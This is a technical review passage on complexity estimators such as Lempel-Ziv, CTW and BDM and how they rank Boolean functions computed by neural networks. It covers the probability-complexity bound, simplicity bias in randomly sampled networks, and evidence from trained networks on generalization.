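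In one test, Erturk and colleagues measured how much a score changes when a single bit flips. They used 10,000 strings of 200 bits for each average.

| Estimator | Mean change, every string equally likely | Mean change, every level equally likely | Second figure on a 0–200 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ76 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| LZ78 | 3.0 | 36 | 35 |
| CTW | 0.18 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Block entropy, 10-bit blocks | 0.41 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
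| BDM | 1.5 | 19 | 7.2 |

LZ76 and LZ78 appear equally sensitive when every string is equally likely, but LZ78 is almost five times as sensitive when the levels are weighted equally. Uniform sampling hides the difference because nearly all strings are already complex, so one more irregular bit hardly matters.

Flipping one bit of a 200-bit string can change its Kolmogorov complexity by at most about log2 200 ≈ 7.6 bits plus a constant, because adding the position of the flipped bit to a program that prints the original string gives a program for the new one. LZ78's average change of 36 is far larger. LZ78 builds each phrase from an earlier one, so one changed bit can shift many later phrase boundaries. BDM's average change of 19 is also large, although it falls to 7.2 after rescaling.

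This affects comparisons between networks whose outputs differ on only a few inputs. With LZ78, a single changed output can make one function look much more complex than the other. LZ76 and CTW are safer for such comparisons.

Erturk and colleagues next sampled 200-bit strings evenly across the levels of one estimator and scored them with another. They did this in both directions for each pair of estimators, because each direction can reveal different disagreements. If some strings score low on estimator A but high on estimator B, sampling evenly across A's levels will find them, but sampling across B's levels may miss them because they are a tiny fraction of the strings that score high on B.

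LZ76 and CTW agreed closely in both directions, except near the top of the scale, where LZ76 scores spread out more. Surprisingly, LZ76 agreed better with CTW, a prediction method, than with LZ78, another parsing method. Erturk and colleagues judged agreement from the shapes of scatter plots rather than a correlation coefficient. All four other estimators also tracked block entropy with 10-bit blocks, and CTW tracked it most closely.

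LZ78 and BDM scores agreed much less. Each measure gave low scores to many strings that scored high on the other. LZ76 and BDM disagreed mainly on the strings discussed earlier, which had low LZ76 and high BDM scores.

The distribution of BDM scores was also unusual. With non-overlapping blocks, it had a series of bumps at every string length tested. The number of distinct blocks almost determines a BDM score, so scores cluster around certain values. A histogram of network complexities measured with BDM could therefore have several peaks even if the networks' real complexities varied smoothly.

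The distribution for the sliding-window version had no bumps, but the probability dropped by about four orders of magnitude at a score of about 400. The curve was roughly exponential on both sides of the drop, with slightly different slopes. Erturk and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Until there is one, a difference in score between two groups of networks on either side of it would be hard to interpret.

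### Why agreement is not accuracy

The agreement between LZ76 and CTW is good evidence that a result found with one does not depend on the details of its algorithm. It does not show that either measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity, because LZ76, CTW and block entropy all detect repeated patterns of symbols and so miss many of the same rules.

Erturk and colleagues used strings of 200 bits. At that length, an eight-bit shift register can produce 4,080 different strings in which no eight-bit pattern repeats. LZ76 needs at least 26 phrases for each, which gives a score of about 199, close to the peak for random strings. CTW also finds almost no predictable structure in them. Both estimators therefore overestimate the complexity of these strings.

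Uniform complexity weighting spreads the samples evenly over levels of estimated complexity, not true complexity. The shift-register strings fall in levels with more than 2^190 members, so a sample of 100,000 strings has essentially no chance of including one. The same is true of any other simple strings with high estimated complexity, because there are too few of them.

Comparing estimators can reveal a pattern that one detects and another misses, but not a pattern that all of them miss. Testing them on strings generated by a known rule can reveal these shared failures, but only for the rules that researchers choose to test. Neither method shows how often networks produce strings whose patterns every estimator misses. Networks could produce them more often than uniform sampling does, since their outputs come from a structured process.

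### How the errors grow on short strings

Every estimator becomes less informative as a truth table gets shorter. Yoran and colleagues show this trend for gzip on samples of 8-bit audio. Gzip reduced 16-byte pieces, the size of a seven-input truth table, to 96.6 per cent of their original size. It reduced 32-byte pieces to 84.6 per cent, 64-byte pieces to 73.6 per cent, 128-byte pieces to 62.2 per cent and one megabyte to 39.8 per cent. The 16-byte figure evidently excludes gzip's 18-byte header and trailer, which would make the file larger than the data.

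Longer pieces of audio compressed better relative to their length, even though the audio was no simpler, because the compressor had more earlier data to learn from and its fixed costs made up a smaller share of the total. Silva and colleagues observed the same effect with Turing machine tapes. One group of machines produced tapes that seemed especially complex when judged by compressed size per symbol, but this was because the tapes were shorter, and they took fewer bits in total.

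The next table compares truth tables for seven, five and four inputs. The K_LZ limits for the shorter strings follow from how many short phrases a binary string can contain. For 128 bits, the table uses the highest and lowest scores observed among random and planted strings.

| | 128 bits | 32 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest K_LZ | 179 | at most 60 | at most 32 |
| Distinct K_LZ values | up to 48 | at most 21 | at most 13 |
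| Smallest step in K_LZ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Parity's K_LZ | 91 | 45 | 28 |
| Parity as a share of the highest K_LZ | 51% | at least 75% | at least 87% |
| Bits to encode 0011 repeated, with KT counts | 15.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Those bits as a share of the string's length | 12% | 35% | 57% |
| Possible DEFLATE sizes | up to 17 | 2 | 1 |

As strings get shorter, the steps in K_LZ become smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the range. One step is about 2 per cent of the distance from the lowest score to the highest at 128 bits, and at least 7 per cent at 16 bits. The 65,536 functions of four inputs share at most 13 scores, an average of more than 5,000 functions per score. Two functions chosen at random have at least a 7.7 per cent chance of a tie, and the actual chance must be higher because most functions score near the top.

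Parity shows how the scores of simple and complex strings converge as the strings get shorter. The program that computes it barely changes with the number of inputs, but its score rises from about half of the highest score at 128 bits to at least 87 per cent at 16 bits. At eight bits, it has the highest score. In a study of four-input or five-input functions, parity would therefore appear complex, even though its score from the same estimator is in the middle of the range for seven inputs.

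Prequential codes lose resolution on short strings for another reason. To encode a string that repeats 0011, a model must learn separate counts for four contexts. The resulting code is 12 per cent of the string's length at 128 bits but 57 per cent at 16 bits. At 16 bits, this leaves little room to distinguish this very regular string from a random one.

File compressors barely distinguish one string from another at these lengths. A four-input truth table has only two bytes, too few for DEFLATE to copy anything, so with the fixed Huffman code every four-input function compresses to four bytes. For five inputs, the 256 tables made of four identical bytes compress to four bytes, and all the others compress to six.

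A program that generates a sequence exactly may still fail to compress it. Silva found 27 cases in which a program correctly predicted a sequence but was at least as long as the observed data. For the number of divisors of each integer, reduced to one bit per term, the program missed the compression requirement by only 0.45 bits. With larger alphabets, the same 104 terms carried more information, and a program of 97.7 bits met the requirement. The 74.5-bit Rule 30 program could not compress a truth table of 32 or 16 bits because it was longer than the table itself.

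For four-input functions, finding the smallest Boolean circuit for each function is a better option than using a compressor, and there are few enough functions to do this by exhaustive search. The result still depends on which logic gates are allowed, but for a given set of gates the search misses no patterns, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

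## Evidence from randomly sampled networks

Researchers can compare the complexity estimates with how often each function appears when they set a network's weights at random. Over millions of samples, some functions appear repeatedly, and a theoretical bound limits how complex a function can be given how often it appears.

### The probability bound

In 2018, Dingle and colleagues derived the bound for computable maps in general. For a neural network, each input to the map is a setting of the weights, and each output is a function. The derivation describes any output x in three steps:

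1. Run the map on every possible input and record the probability P(x) of each output.
2. Assign each output a code word of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short words.
3. Use the code word for x as its description. A decoder that has the map and the number of inputs can repeat the first two steps and look the word up.

Given the map and the number of inputs, the complexity of x is therefore at most −log2 P(x) plus a constant, so a complex output must be rare. An output that appears once in a thousand draws, for example, can be described in about 11 bits once the map is known.

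To make this testable, Dingle and colleagues replaced the true complexity with a computable estimate K̃ and added two constants, a and b, to absorb the difference:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) + b).

They subtract b where the network studies add it, which only changes its sign. The bound has five conditions:

- The map must be simple, with a description much shorter than that of a typical output.
- It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can be more common than others.
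- It must have many outputs.
- It must be nonlinear.
- It must not produce a large share of pseudorandom outputs, because estimators would score these as complex.

The first condition excludes some maps that resemble networks. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit inputs by a fixed matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and thresholded the results. Some outputs were far more common than others, but an output's probability did not depend on its complexity. The details of the random matrix largely determined which outputs were common. When each row of the matrix was instead a shifted copy of one simple row, the map favoured simple outputs.

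Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet this condition because the length of an architecture's description grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, whereas a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits to describe. The argument is convincing for large n, but at seven inputs a program that evaluates a network is probably longer than the 128-bit truth table, so the evidence for the bound at that size is experimental.

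For K_LZ at seven inputs, the usual recipe gives a slope a of about 0.72. The default for b is 0, but researchers can also fit b to a small sample. With b = 0, the bound limits the probability of a constant function to about 3 per cent, which is too low for some networks. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) that the probability of the constant-0 function in seven-input ReLU networks approaches one half as the network gets deeper. For such networks, b would have to be at least about 4.

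### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on their ReLU network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, after checking that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. They drew the weights at random up to 10^10 times and ranked the functions by how often they appeared.

The frequencies closely followed a form of Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

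P(rank r) = 1 ÷ (88.7 × r).

The constant 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, which makes the probabilities of all the functions add up to about 1, so the law has no adjustable parameters. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the overall curve.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared probability with complexity using samples of 10^8 draws. Every high-probability function had a low K_LZ, and the highest probability at each K_LZ fell roughly exponentially with increasing K_LZ, as the bound requires.

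This result also tests the estimator. A function that appears 100 times in 10^8 draws has a probability of about 10^−6, so about 21 bits are enough to describe it, given the network. If such a function had a K_LZ of 150, the estimator would have failed to detect a pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no function with both high probability and high K_LZ, which they count as support for the condition on pseudorandom outputs.

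The test can detect patterns only in functions that appear more than once in the sample. Suppose a network spread 10 per cent of its probability evenly over 10^15 pseudorandom functions. Each could be described in about 54 bits, given the network, but would probably have a K_LZ near the maximum. A sample of 10^8 draws would contain about 10 million of these functions, but the chance that any of them appeared twice would be only about 5 per cent. The test would then be unable to distinguish them from truly complex functions. The sampling experiments therefore show that K_LZ does not badly overestimate the complexity of the most common functions, but they leave the question open for the rest.

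### Functions that appear only once

A function that appears once in 10^8 draws has an observed frequency of 10^−8, but its true probability may be far lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues show that samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws all overestimate the probability of the rarest functions. Their plots of probability against complexity therefore leave out functions that appear only once.

This removes most of the sampled networks. If Zipf's law holds at every rank, about 84 per cent of the draws in a sample of 10^8 produce a function that appears exactly once. Half of these functions would have a true probability below 10^−24. The plots therefore describe only the 16 per cent or so of random networks that compute the most common functions.

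The 84 per cent figure depends on extending the law far beyond the ranks that anyone has observed. Perceptrons, which are networks with a single neuron, can test this kind of extrapolation because the number of functions they can compute is known. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues fitted a slightly different power law to the ranks of seven-input perceptrons and used it to estimate that there are 7.6 billion functions, which is 91 per cent of the true number. However, when they sampled all the functions of a five-input perceptron, the rarest ones deviated from the law.

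Smaller networks avoid the sampling problem. There are only 65,536 functions of four inputs, so each appears about 1,500 times on average in 10^8 draws. In the 2023 version of their study, Mingard and colleagues sampled four-input networks and found that some functions appeared far less often than they would if all were equally likely. But K_LZ is very coarse for strings as short as these functions' 16-bit truth tables, so their complexity is hard to estimate.

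### Replacing K_LZ with other measures

A relation between probability and K_LZ could come from a peculiarity of Lempel-Ziv parsing, so Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other measures:

- entropy, which depends only on the share of ones in the truth table and is 0 for a constant function and 1 for equal numbers of zeros and ones;
- the number of operations in a small Boolean expression for the function;
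- a sensitivity measure, which adds the fraction of one-bit changes to the input that change the output to the same fraction for two-bit changes;
- the critical sample ratio, with inputs one bit apart counted as nearby.

With each measure, the most probable functions were simple. Artefacts of input order cannot explain this, because they affect only K_LZ.

The alternatives share weaknesses, though. Parity needs a large expression and has the maximum entropy and critical sample ratio. Its sensitivity score is 1, because every one-bit change alters the output and no two-bit change does. A typical coin-toss function also scores about 1, with one half from each term. If networks often computed parity, it would appear by all these measures to be a complex function that was unexpectedly common.

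Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They drew 250 sets of weights and recorded how the network labelled the pictures with each set. A labelling of 1,000 pictures is unlikely to appear twice, so they could not estimate probabilities by counting. Instead, they approximated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of an infinitely wide network. Labellings with a low critical sample ratio were more probable. This extends the relation to a larger network, but both quantities are approximations.

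### Entropy as a rival explanation

The success of entropy raises the possibility that networks are biased only towards unbalanced functions, those with many more zeros than ones or the reverse. Unbalanced truth tables tend to be compressible, so probability would then fall as K_LZ rises even if the network had no bias towards other kinds of pattern.

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a perceptron does have such a preference. Their perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results without a constant bias term, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0. The theorem applies to any continuous distribution of weights that is unchanged when the sign of any weight flips, such as independent zero-mean Gaussians. With n input bits, the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

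The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Each of the 2^n choices of signs gives a different number of ones. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, for example, the four choices are:

| First weight | Second weight | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0010 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0101 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0111 | 3 |

All choices of signs are equally likely, so all four counts are too. For seven inputs, each count has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has no ones, so it has a probability of 1/128 by itself. The perceptron can compute seven functions with a single 1, and their average probability is 1/896. Many more functions have 64 ones, and they also share a total probability of 1/128.

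This bias implies a bias towards functions with small Boolean expressions. Mingard and colleagues show that a function with t ones has an expression with fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) connectives such as AND and OR. At seven inputs, functions with 0, 1 or 127 ones need fewer than 14 connectives, and at least 3 in 128 random perceptrons compute one of these functions. Almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs need more. This argument proves that the bias exists, which the sampling results do not, and it uses no compressor.

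Entropy is only part of the explanation, however. Among the functions with 64 ones, the seven that perceptrons produce most often are the copying functions, which have the maximum entropy but a low K_LZ. The most common function with 64 ones is also more probable than the most common one with 47 ones. If only entropy mattered, the functions with 47 ones would be more probable, because they have lower entropy and the perceptron can compute fewer of them.

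A perceptron with n inputs and weights uniform between −1 and 1 copies its last input with a probability of exactly 1 ÷ (2^n × n!), or one in 3,840 for five inputs. This requires the last weight to be positive, the others to be negative, and the last to be larger than the sum of the others' absolute values. The average function with 16 ones has a probability of about one in 11,800, so the copying function is about three times as common. With Gaussian weights, it is about ten times as common as the average. The weight distribution therefore changes the relative probabilities of functions with equal entropy, but not the probability of each count of ones.

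If the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so exactly half its outputs are ones. Every function then has the same entropy, so entropy can no longer explain why some functions are more probable than others. When Mingard and colleagues sampled small perceptrons of this kind, functions with a lower K_LZ were still more common.

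Both tests used perceptrons, which cannot compute most Boolean functions. Networks with hidden layers also favour low entropy. Mingard and colleagues prove that, in very wide ReLU networks without bias terms, each additional layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. To check whether such a network also prefers some balanced functions over others, one could look for repeats in a random sample. There are about 2.4 × 10^37 seven-input functions with 64 ones. If all of them were equally likely, even a network that produced nothing else would almost never repeat one in 10^8 draws.

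### Simple functions that networks rarely produce

The bound limits a function's probability only from above, so a simple function can be rare. Mingard and colleagues (2023) give the example of 1001 repeated eight times, the truth table of a five-input function that outputs 1 when its last two inputs are equal. This function never appeared in 10^8 draws from a network that strongly favours simple functions.

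K_LZ gives this function a score of 20. If we take 60 as the highest score for a 32-bit string and set b to 0, the bound would allow the function to appear about 61,000 times. Its true probability is therefore probably at least a factor of about 61,000 (16 bits) below the bound. K_LZ also gives a score of 20 to 0011 repeated eight times, the output of a function that just copies one input.

| Function of five inputs | K_LZ | Entropy | Sensitivity measure |
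|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy input 4 (0011 repeated) | 20 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Inputs 4 and 5 are equal (1001 repeated) | 20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Parity | 45 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Typical coin-toss function | up to 60 | near 1 | about 1.0 |

The sensitivity measure does separate the two functions. It gives the equality function the same score as parity and a typical coin-toss function, so by that measure its rarity is expected. A single neuron can copy an input, but testing whether two inputs are equal requires several neurons with suitable weights. The network seems more likely to produce functions that are easy for its neurons to compute, and these only partly overlap with functions that have short programs.

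In a later paper, Dingle and colleagues explain why such exceptions cannot take up much of the total probability. Suppose a map has n-bit inputs, so that 2^n × P(x) of them produce the output x. One can describe any of these inputs, p, by giving x and the position of p among the inputs that produce x. This gives

K(p) ≤ K(x) + n + log2 P(x) + a constant.

If P(x) is Δ bits below the bound 2^−K(x), then every input that produces x has a complexity of at most about n − Δ. Few inputs are that simple, so all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), apart from an unknown constant factor. For Δ = 16, this limit is about 0.003 per cent.

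Dingle and colleagues checked the prediction on several maps, including a perceptron with rounded weights and the two-layer network of Valle Pérez and colleagues. The combined probability fell with distance from the bound roughly as predicted. As a result, plots made by sampling weights consist mainly of functions near the bound, and functions far below it rarely appear, however many there are.

A low K_LZ is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular function will appear. The bound is more useful for predicting what a typical random network computes.

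### Probability by level of complexity

Even if each simple function is far more probable than each complex one, a random network may still usually compute a complex function, because complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, reflects both the probability of each function and the number of functions. It is also easier to measure than P(f), the probability of a single function f, because every draw counts towards its level of complexity, even if its function appears only once.

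*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) compared P(K) for networks with different strengths of bias. The networks had seven inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and the tanh activation function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Their weights were drawn from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations, or weight scales, from 1 to 8.

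A larger weight scale weakens the bias because large weights amplify small differences between inputs, so that after many layers the network processes similar inputs as if they were unrelated. Small weights keep similar inputs similar from one layer to the next. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, the outputs for different inputs become independent and every function is equally likely. In the experiments, however, the weight scale had almost no effect on the bias of ReLU networks. Without bias terms, multiplying all of a ReLU network's weights by a positive number never changes the sign of its output.

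At a weight scale of 1, P(K) was nearly flat across the range of K_LZ. At a scale of 8, it rose steeply towards complex functions, even though the network still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions at this scale were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not outweigh the far greater number of complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues obtained the estimate of 10^25 by extrapolating the observed curve to lower complexities along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The estimate implies that each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, so these functions would almost never appear in 10^8 draws. Results for five-input networks give the extrapolation some support. Constant functions did appear in those networks at scale 8, and P(K) clearly grew exponentially with complexity.

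The contrast between the two scales also appears with complexity measures other than K_LZ. In the 2023 version of the study, Mingard and colleagues also plotted P(K) using entropy and Boolean expression size. The curves differed in detail, but with all three measures the networks at scale 8 were much closer to a uniform choice of functions than those at scale 1. Random networks that classify handwritten digits showed a similar shift, measured by the critical sample ratio, when the scale rose from 1 to 2.

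### Does the bias exactly cancel the growth?

The 2023 version describes the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. The wording in the 2025 version is that it "exactly counteracts" this growth, which requires P(f) to fall exactly as fast as the number of functions grows. But the only observation behind this stronger wording is that P(K) is nearly flat when K is estimated with K_LZ, and whether a distribution is flat depends on the scale.

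The theorem about perceptrons provides an exact example. For seven inputs, the number of ones is uniformly distributed from 0 to 127. Counts from 41 to 87, about 37 per cent of the total, give an entropy above 0.9. Only three counts, with about 2 per cent of the probability, give an entropy below 0.1. The distribution of entropy therefore rises towards complex functions even though the distribution of the number of ones is flat.

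K_LZ has a similar problem because it stretches out the scores of the most complex strings. Suppose nearly all uniformly random functions have a K_LZ of at least 140. This range contains 12 of the 48 possible values, so a flat P(K_LZ) would give it a quarter of the probability. On an ideal scale, all but about one in a thousand of the same functions would fall within the top ten bits out of 128. A flat distribution on that scale would give those ten bits only about 8 per cent of the probability, so the distribution cannot be flat on both scales.

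P(K) is also sensitive to small errors in the slope. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^−K, P(K) would grow by a factor of about 7,000 from the simplest functions to the most complex. The estimated slope for K_LZ is too rough to distinguish these two cases. The measurements support the claim that, at a weight scale of 1, the bias offsets most of the growth in the number of functions, but they don't show that the cancellation is exact.

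### How the bias depends on the architecture

The effect of depth varies with the type of neuron. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with zero to eight hidden layers, using a million draws for each. Complex functions became more common as depth increased from zero to two layers, probably because the larger networks could compute more functions. Beyond two layers, the distribution shifted towards simpler functions. In tanh networks with large weights, Mingard and colleagues found that deeper networks produced more complex functions.

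*Neural Redshift* reports a similar dependence for networks with real-valued inputs, based partly on Lempel-Ziv scores of their rounded outputs. Teney and colleagues found that random networks are strongly biased toward certain levels of complexity, but not always the lowest. The bias toward simple functions depended on components such as ReLU neurons, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the values within a layer). Other designs were biased toward more complex functions, and transformers inherited the biases of their components.

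These scores came from grids with thousands of points, so the limits of 128-bit strings cannot explain the differences between architectures. Because of these differences, a P(K) curve from one small ReLU or tanh network cannot safely be applied to networks with other components or weight scales.

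## Evidence from trained networks

Sampling random weights shows what a network tends to compute before training. To help explain learning, the complexity estimates must also predict something about trained networks, such as their error rate on new inputs.

### Training on half of a truth table

Mingard and colleagues (2025) trained their ten-layer tanh networks on target functions of seven variables with a wide range of K_LZ. They trained each network on 64 randomly chosen inputs until it got all 64 outputs right, then measured its generalization error, the fraction of wrong outputs on the other 64 inputs. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target, with new initial weights each time.

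Valle Pérez and colleagues had found that standard training often fails to reach a perfect score on such small problems. Both groups therefore used a variant called advSGD, which trains the network more on examples it has recently got wrong.

At a weight scale of 1, where the simplicity bias is strong, the networks predicted simple targets well and made more errors as the target's K_LZ rose. At a scale of 8, where the bias is weaker, networks did much worse on the simple targets. Networks at both scales did poorly on the most complex targets. Guessing would get about half the new outputs wrong at every level of complexity.

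Earlier studies observed that networks were biased towards simple functions and generalized well, but those studies could not change the bias much. Here the bias varied while the architecture, targets and training method stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the bias affects generalization.

The procedure uses only one target for each value of K_LZ. The error bars therefore show how much the results varied between training runs, not between functions with the same K_LZ value.

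### Nearly constant targets

Mingard and colleagues needed simple targets, which uniform sampling almost never produces. In the 2023 version, they describe generating them by shuffling strings with a chosen number of ones, a million times for each number, and grouping the results by K_LZ. Drawing the targets from random networks would have brought in any other biases those networks have.

A shuffled string rarely has a low K_LZ unless nearly all its symbols are the same. One example is the string of 40 zeros, a 1, 60 zeros, another 1 and 26 zeros. It has four phrases forwards and five backwards, so its K_LZ is 31.5, one of the target complexities in the study. A learner that always answered 0 would be wrong on only 1.6 per cent of inputs.

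The string with eight scattered ones has a K_LZ of 63, and the same rule would be wrong on 6.3 per cent of its inputs. For a typical coin-toss function, it would be wrong on about half. The rule's error also rises with K_LZ, so the main experiment alone cannot show that networks exploit any regularity beyond the most common output.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this possibility with targets that each had 64 zeros and 64 ones, so a constant answer would be wrong half the time. The networks' error still varied considerably and tended to rise with the target's K_LZ. It also rose with the sensitivity measure, which depends on how often small changes to the input change the output.

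The error rates in this test are not directly comparable with those in the main experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 64 training inputs with replacement and measured the error over all 128 inputs. The draws cover about 50 different inputs on average, so a network that learned those outputs and guessed the rest would have an error of about 30 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their generator strongly favours low entropy. For some additional experiments, they made targets by repeating a short random block. One was 10011010 repeated 16 times, which has equal numbers of zeros and ones and a K_LZ of 42. These targets remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, but they are simple in another way, because a function built from repeated eight-bit blocks ignores four of its seven inputs. A network could therefore do well just by learning which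 inputs to ignore.

The test with balanced targets is therefore the better evidence that K_LZ predicts generalization for reasons other than entropy. It does not show which of the properties that affect K_LZ makes a function easier to learn.

### The functions that networks learn

Mingard and colleagues also computed the K_LZ of each function a network learned, including its outputs on the training inputs. At a weight scale of 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target. At a scale of 8, the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target.

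For one simple target, some correlation between error and learned complexity is unavoidable, because a wrong output usually interrupts a regular string and adds phrases to its parse. The difference in results between the two weight scales is more informative, because it shows that the networks fitted the same kind of data with different kinds of function.

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the complexity of the learned functions from the behaviour of untrained networks. Their formula is

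P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

P(K) is the distribution of complexity before training, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the fraction of all inputs on which a function disagrees with the target. The average is over the five functions closest to the target at each level of complexity. The factor (1 − ε)^m approximates the chance that a function fits all the training examples. For instance, it gives a function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs about a 1.6 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. If the 64 inputs are all different, as they were here, the exact figure is about 0.3 per cent.

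Despite this approximation, the predicted distributions were close to the measured ones at both weight scales, for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The close match supports the idea that training selects functions in roughly the same way as sampling weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had tested that idea on individual functions. They trained networks on 118 of the 128 outputs of a target function with a K_LZ of 84, which left only 1,024 functions that fit the training data. For each of these functions, they compared how often training found it with its probability under a Gaussian process. The two agreed closely, but the agreement was significantly worse when they gave the Gaussian process a smaller weight scale.

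Neither result requires K_LZ to be close to Kolmogorov complexity. The prediction formula uses K_LZ only to sort functions into groups, so it could also work with a measure only weakly related to program length.

### A learner with a complexity limit

Another experiment set a maximum K_LZ for the functions a learner could choose. Each learner received 100 of the 128 correct outputs, which left 2^28 (about 268 million) functions that fit, few enough to list in full. The unbiased learner chose uniformly among those within the limit. Mingard and colleagues trained 5,000 neural networks without this limit, then discarded those whose functions exceeded it.

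When the limit was below the target's K_LZ, the learners usually could not fit all the training data. Their error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's K_LZ. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew roughly linearly with the limit, while the error of networks with a weight scale of 1 barely changed. Those networks almost never learned functions with a K_LZ above about 70, so limits above that excluded almost nothing. The networks with a weight scale of 8 produced no solutions with a K_LZ below about 70.

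The unbiased learner's results follow a standard bound from learning theory. If a learner chooses from a set H of functions and fits m random examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error is at most

1 − exp(−(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m),

where |H| is the number of functions in the set. With 100 examples and about a million functions, the error is at most 17 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

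This bound depends on the number of functions, not on their simplicity. A million functions chosen at random would give the same guarantee if they included the target. Mingard and colleagues make a similar point about the functions with exactly 32 ones. Fewer than one in 200 million functions of seven inputs are of this kind, so knowing that the target is one of them would help a learner, although most of them are complex. Limiting K_LZ therefore helps the unbiased learner when the target is below the limit, but any equally small set containing the target could help as much.

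### Learnable targets with maximal scores

Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute the networks' success on some targets with maximum K_LZ to a stronger notion of simplicity than K_LZ captures.

These targets came from random weights in the same network, which allows another explanation. If training selects functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce them, a network should beat guessing on targets drawn from that distribution, whatever made some functions more probable than others. The result shows that K_LZ misses a property that matters for learning, but that property need not be having a short program.

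A better test would use targets with short descriptions unrelated to the network, such as the shift-register strings described earlier.

### Parity and equality

Some targets, such as parity, have short programs that do not come from a network. Parity on five inputs has 32 outputs, and Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 16 of them. They also trained networks on two other functions whose truth tables repeat a four-bit block. The table gives the results for a weight scale of 1. Its fourth column refers to disjunctive normal form (DNF), a way of writing a Boolean function as an OR of ANDs.

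| Target with five inputs | K_LZ | Entropy | Terms in shortest DNF | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy input 4 (0011 repeated) | 20 | 1 | 1 | Good |
| Inputs 4 and 5 are equal (1001 repeated) | 20 | 1 | 2 | Poor |
| Parity | 45 | 1 | 16 | Worse than guessing |

The first two functions have the same K_LZ and the same entropy, and both ignore the first three inputs, so something else must explain why networks learned one better than the other. The result agrees with the evidence from random networks, which never produced the equality function in 10^8 draws.

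Parity has a very short program, but K_LZ ranks it as fairly complex at this size. The failure on parity is therefore stronger evidence against program length as a predictor of learning than against K_LZ.

The networks may have done worse than guessing because they tend to give similar inputs the same output. Changing any one input bit reverses parity, so an input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite output. With 16 training inputs, about 98 per cent of the remaining inputs have at least one such neighbour in the training set. A learner that copied the output of the nearest training example would be wrong on all of these.

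Copying the nearest training example cannot fully explain the results for seven inputs. Networks trained on 100 of the 128 outputs generalized well on both parity and the equality function. For parity, copying the nearest example would have given the wrong answer on nearly every new input, so the networks must have found a more general rule.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set partly explains the improvement. The two experiments cannot isolate its effect because they differ in both the number of inputs and the share of the truth table used for training (50 per cent and 78 per cent). They do show that whether a network can learn a function depends on how much data it has, which a single complexity score for the function does not measure.

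### Short formulas and small weights

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, proposes measuring a function's complexity by the length of its shortest expression in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It proves that the architectures of a simplified network with discrete weights correspond one-to-one with DNF expressions. The length of a function's shortest DNF then corresponds to the smallest weights with which the network can compute it.

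In this model, random weights exponentially favour functions with short disjunctive normal forms (DNFs). The network can learn these functions from examples, but not functions that need long DNFs. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, strengthens the bias and significantly improves generalization. Mingard explains this effect as a penalty on DNF length.

DNF length gives a clearer reason for the bias than a correlation with K_LZ does, because it describes both the function and the weights needed to compute it. It also doesn't depend on the order of the inputs in the truth table, and it ranks the three functions in the table above in the same order as the networks' success in learning them.

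DNF length can still differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. The function "(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and (x5 or x6)" outputs 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. Its shortest DNF has eight terms, one for each way of choosing one input from each pair. The function's negation outputs 1 when both inputs in some pair are 0, which takes only three terms. A one-line program converts either function into the other, and their K_LZ scores are identical.

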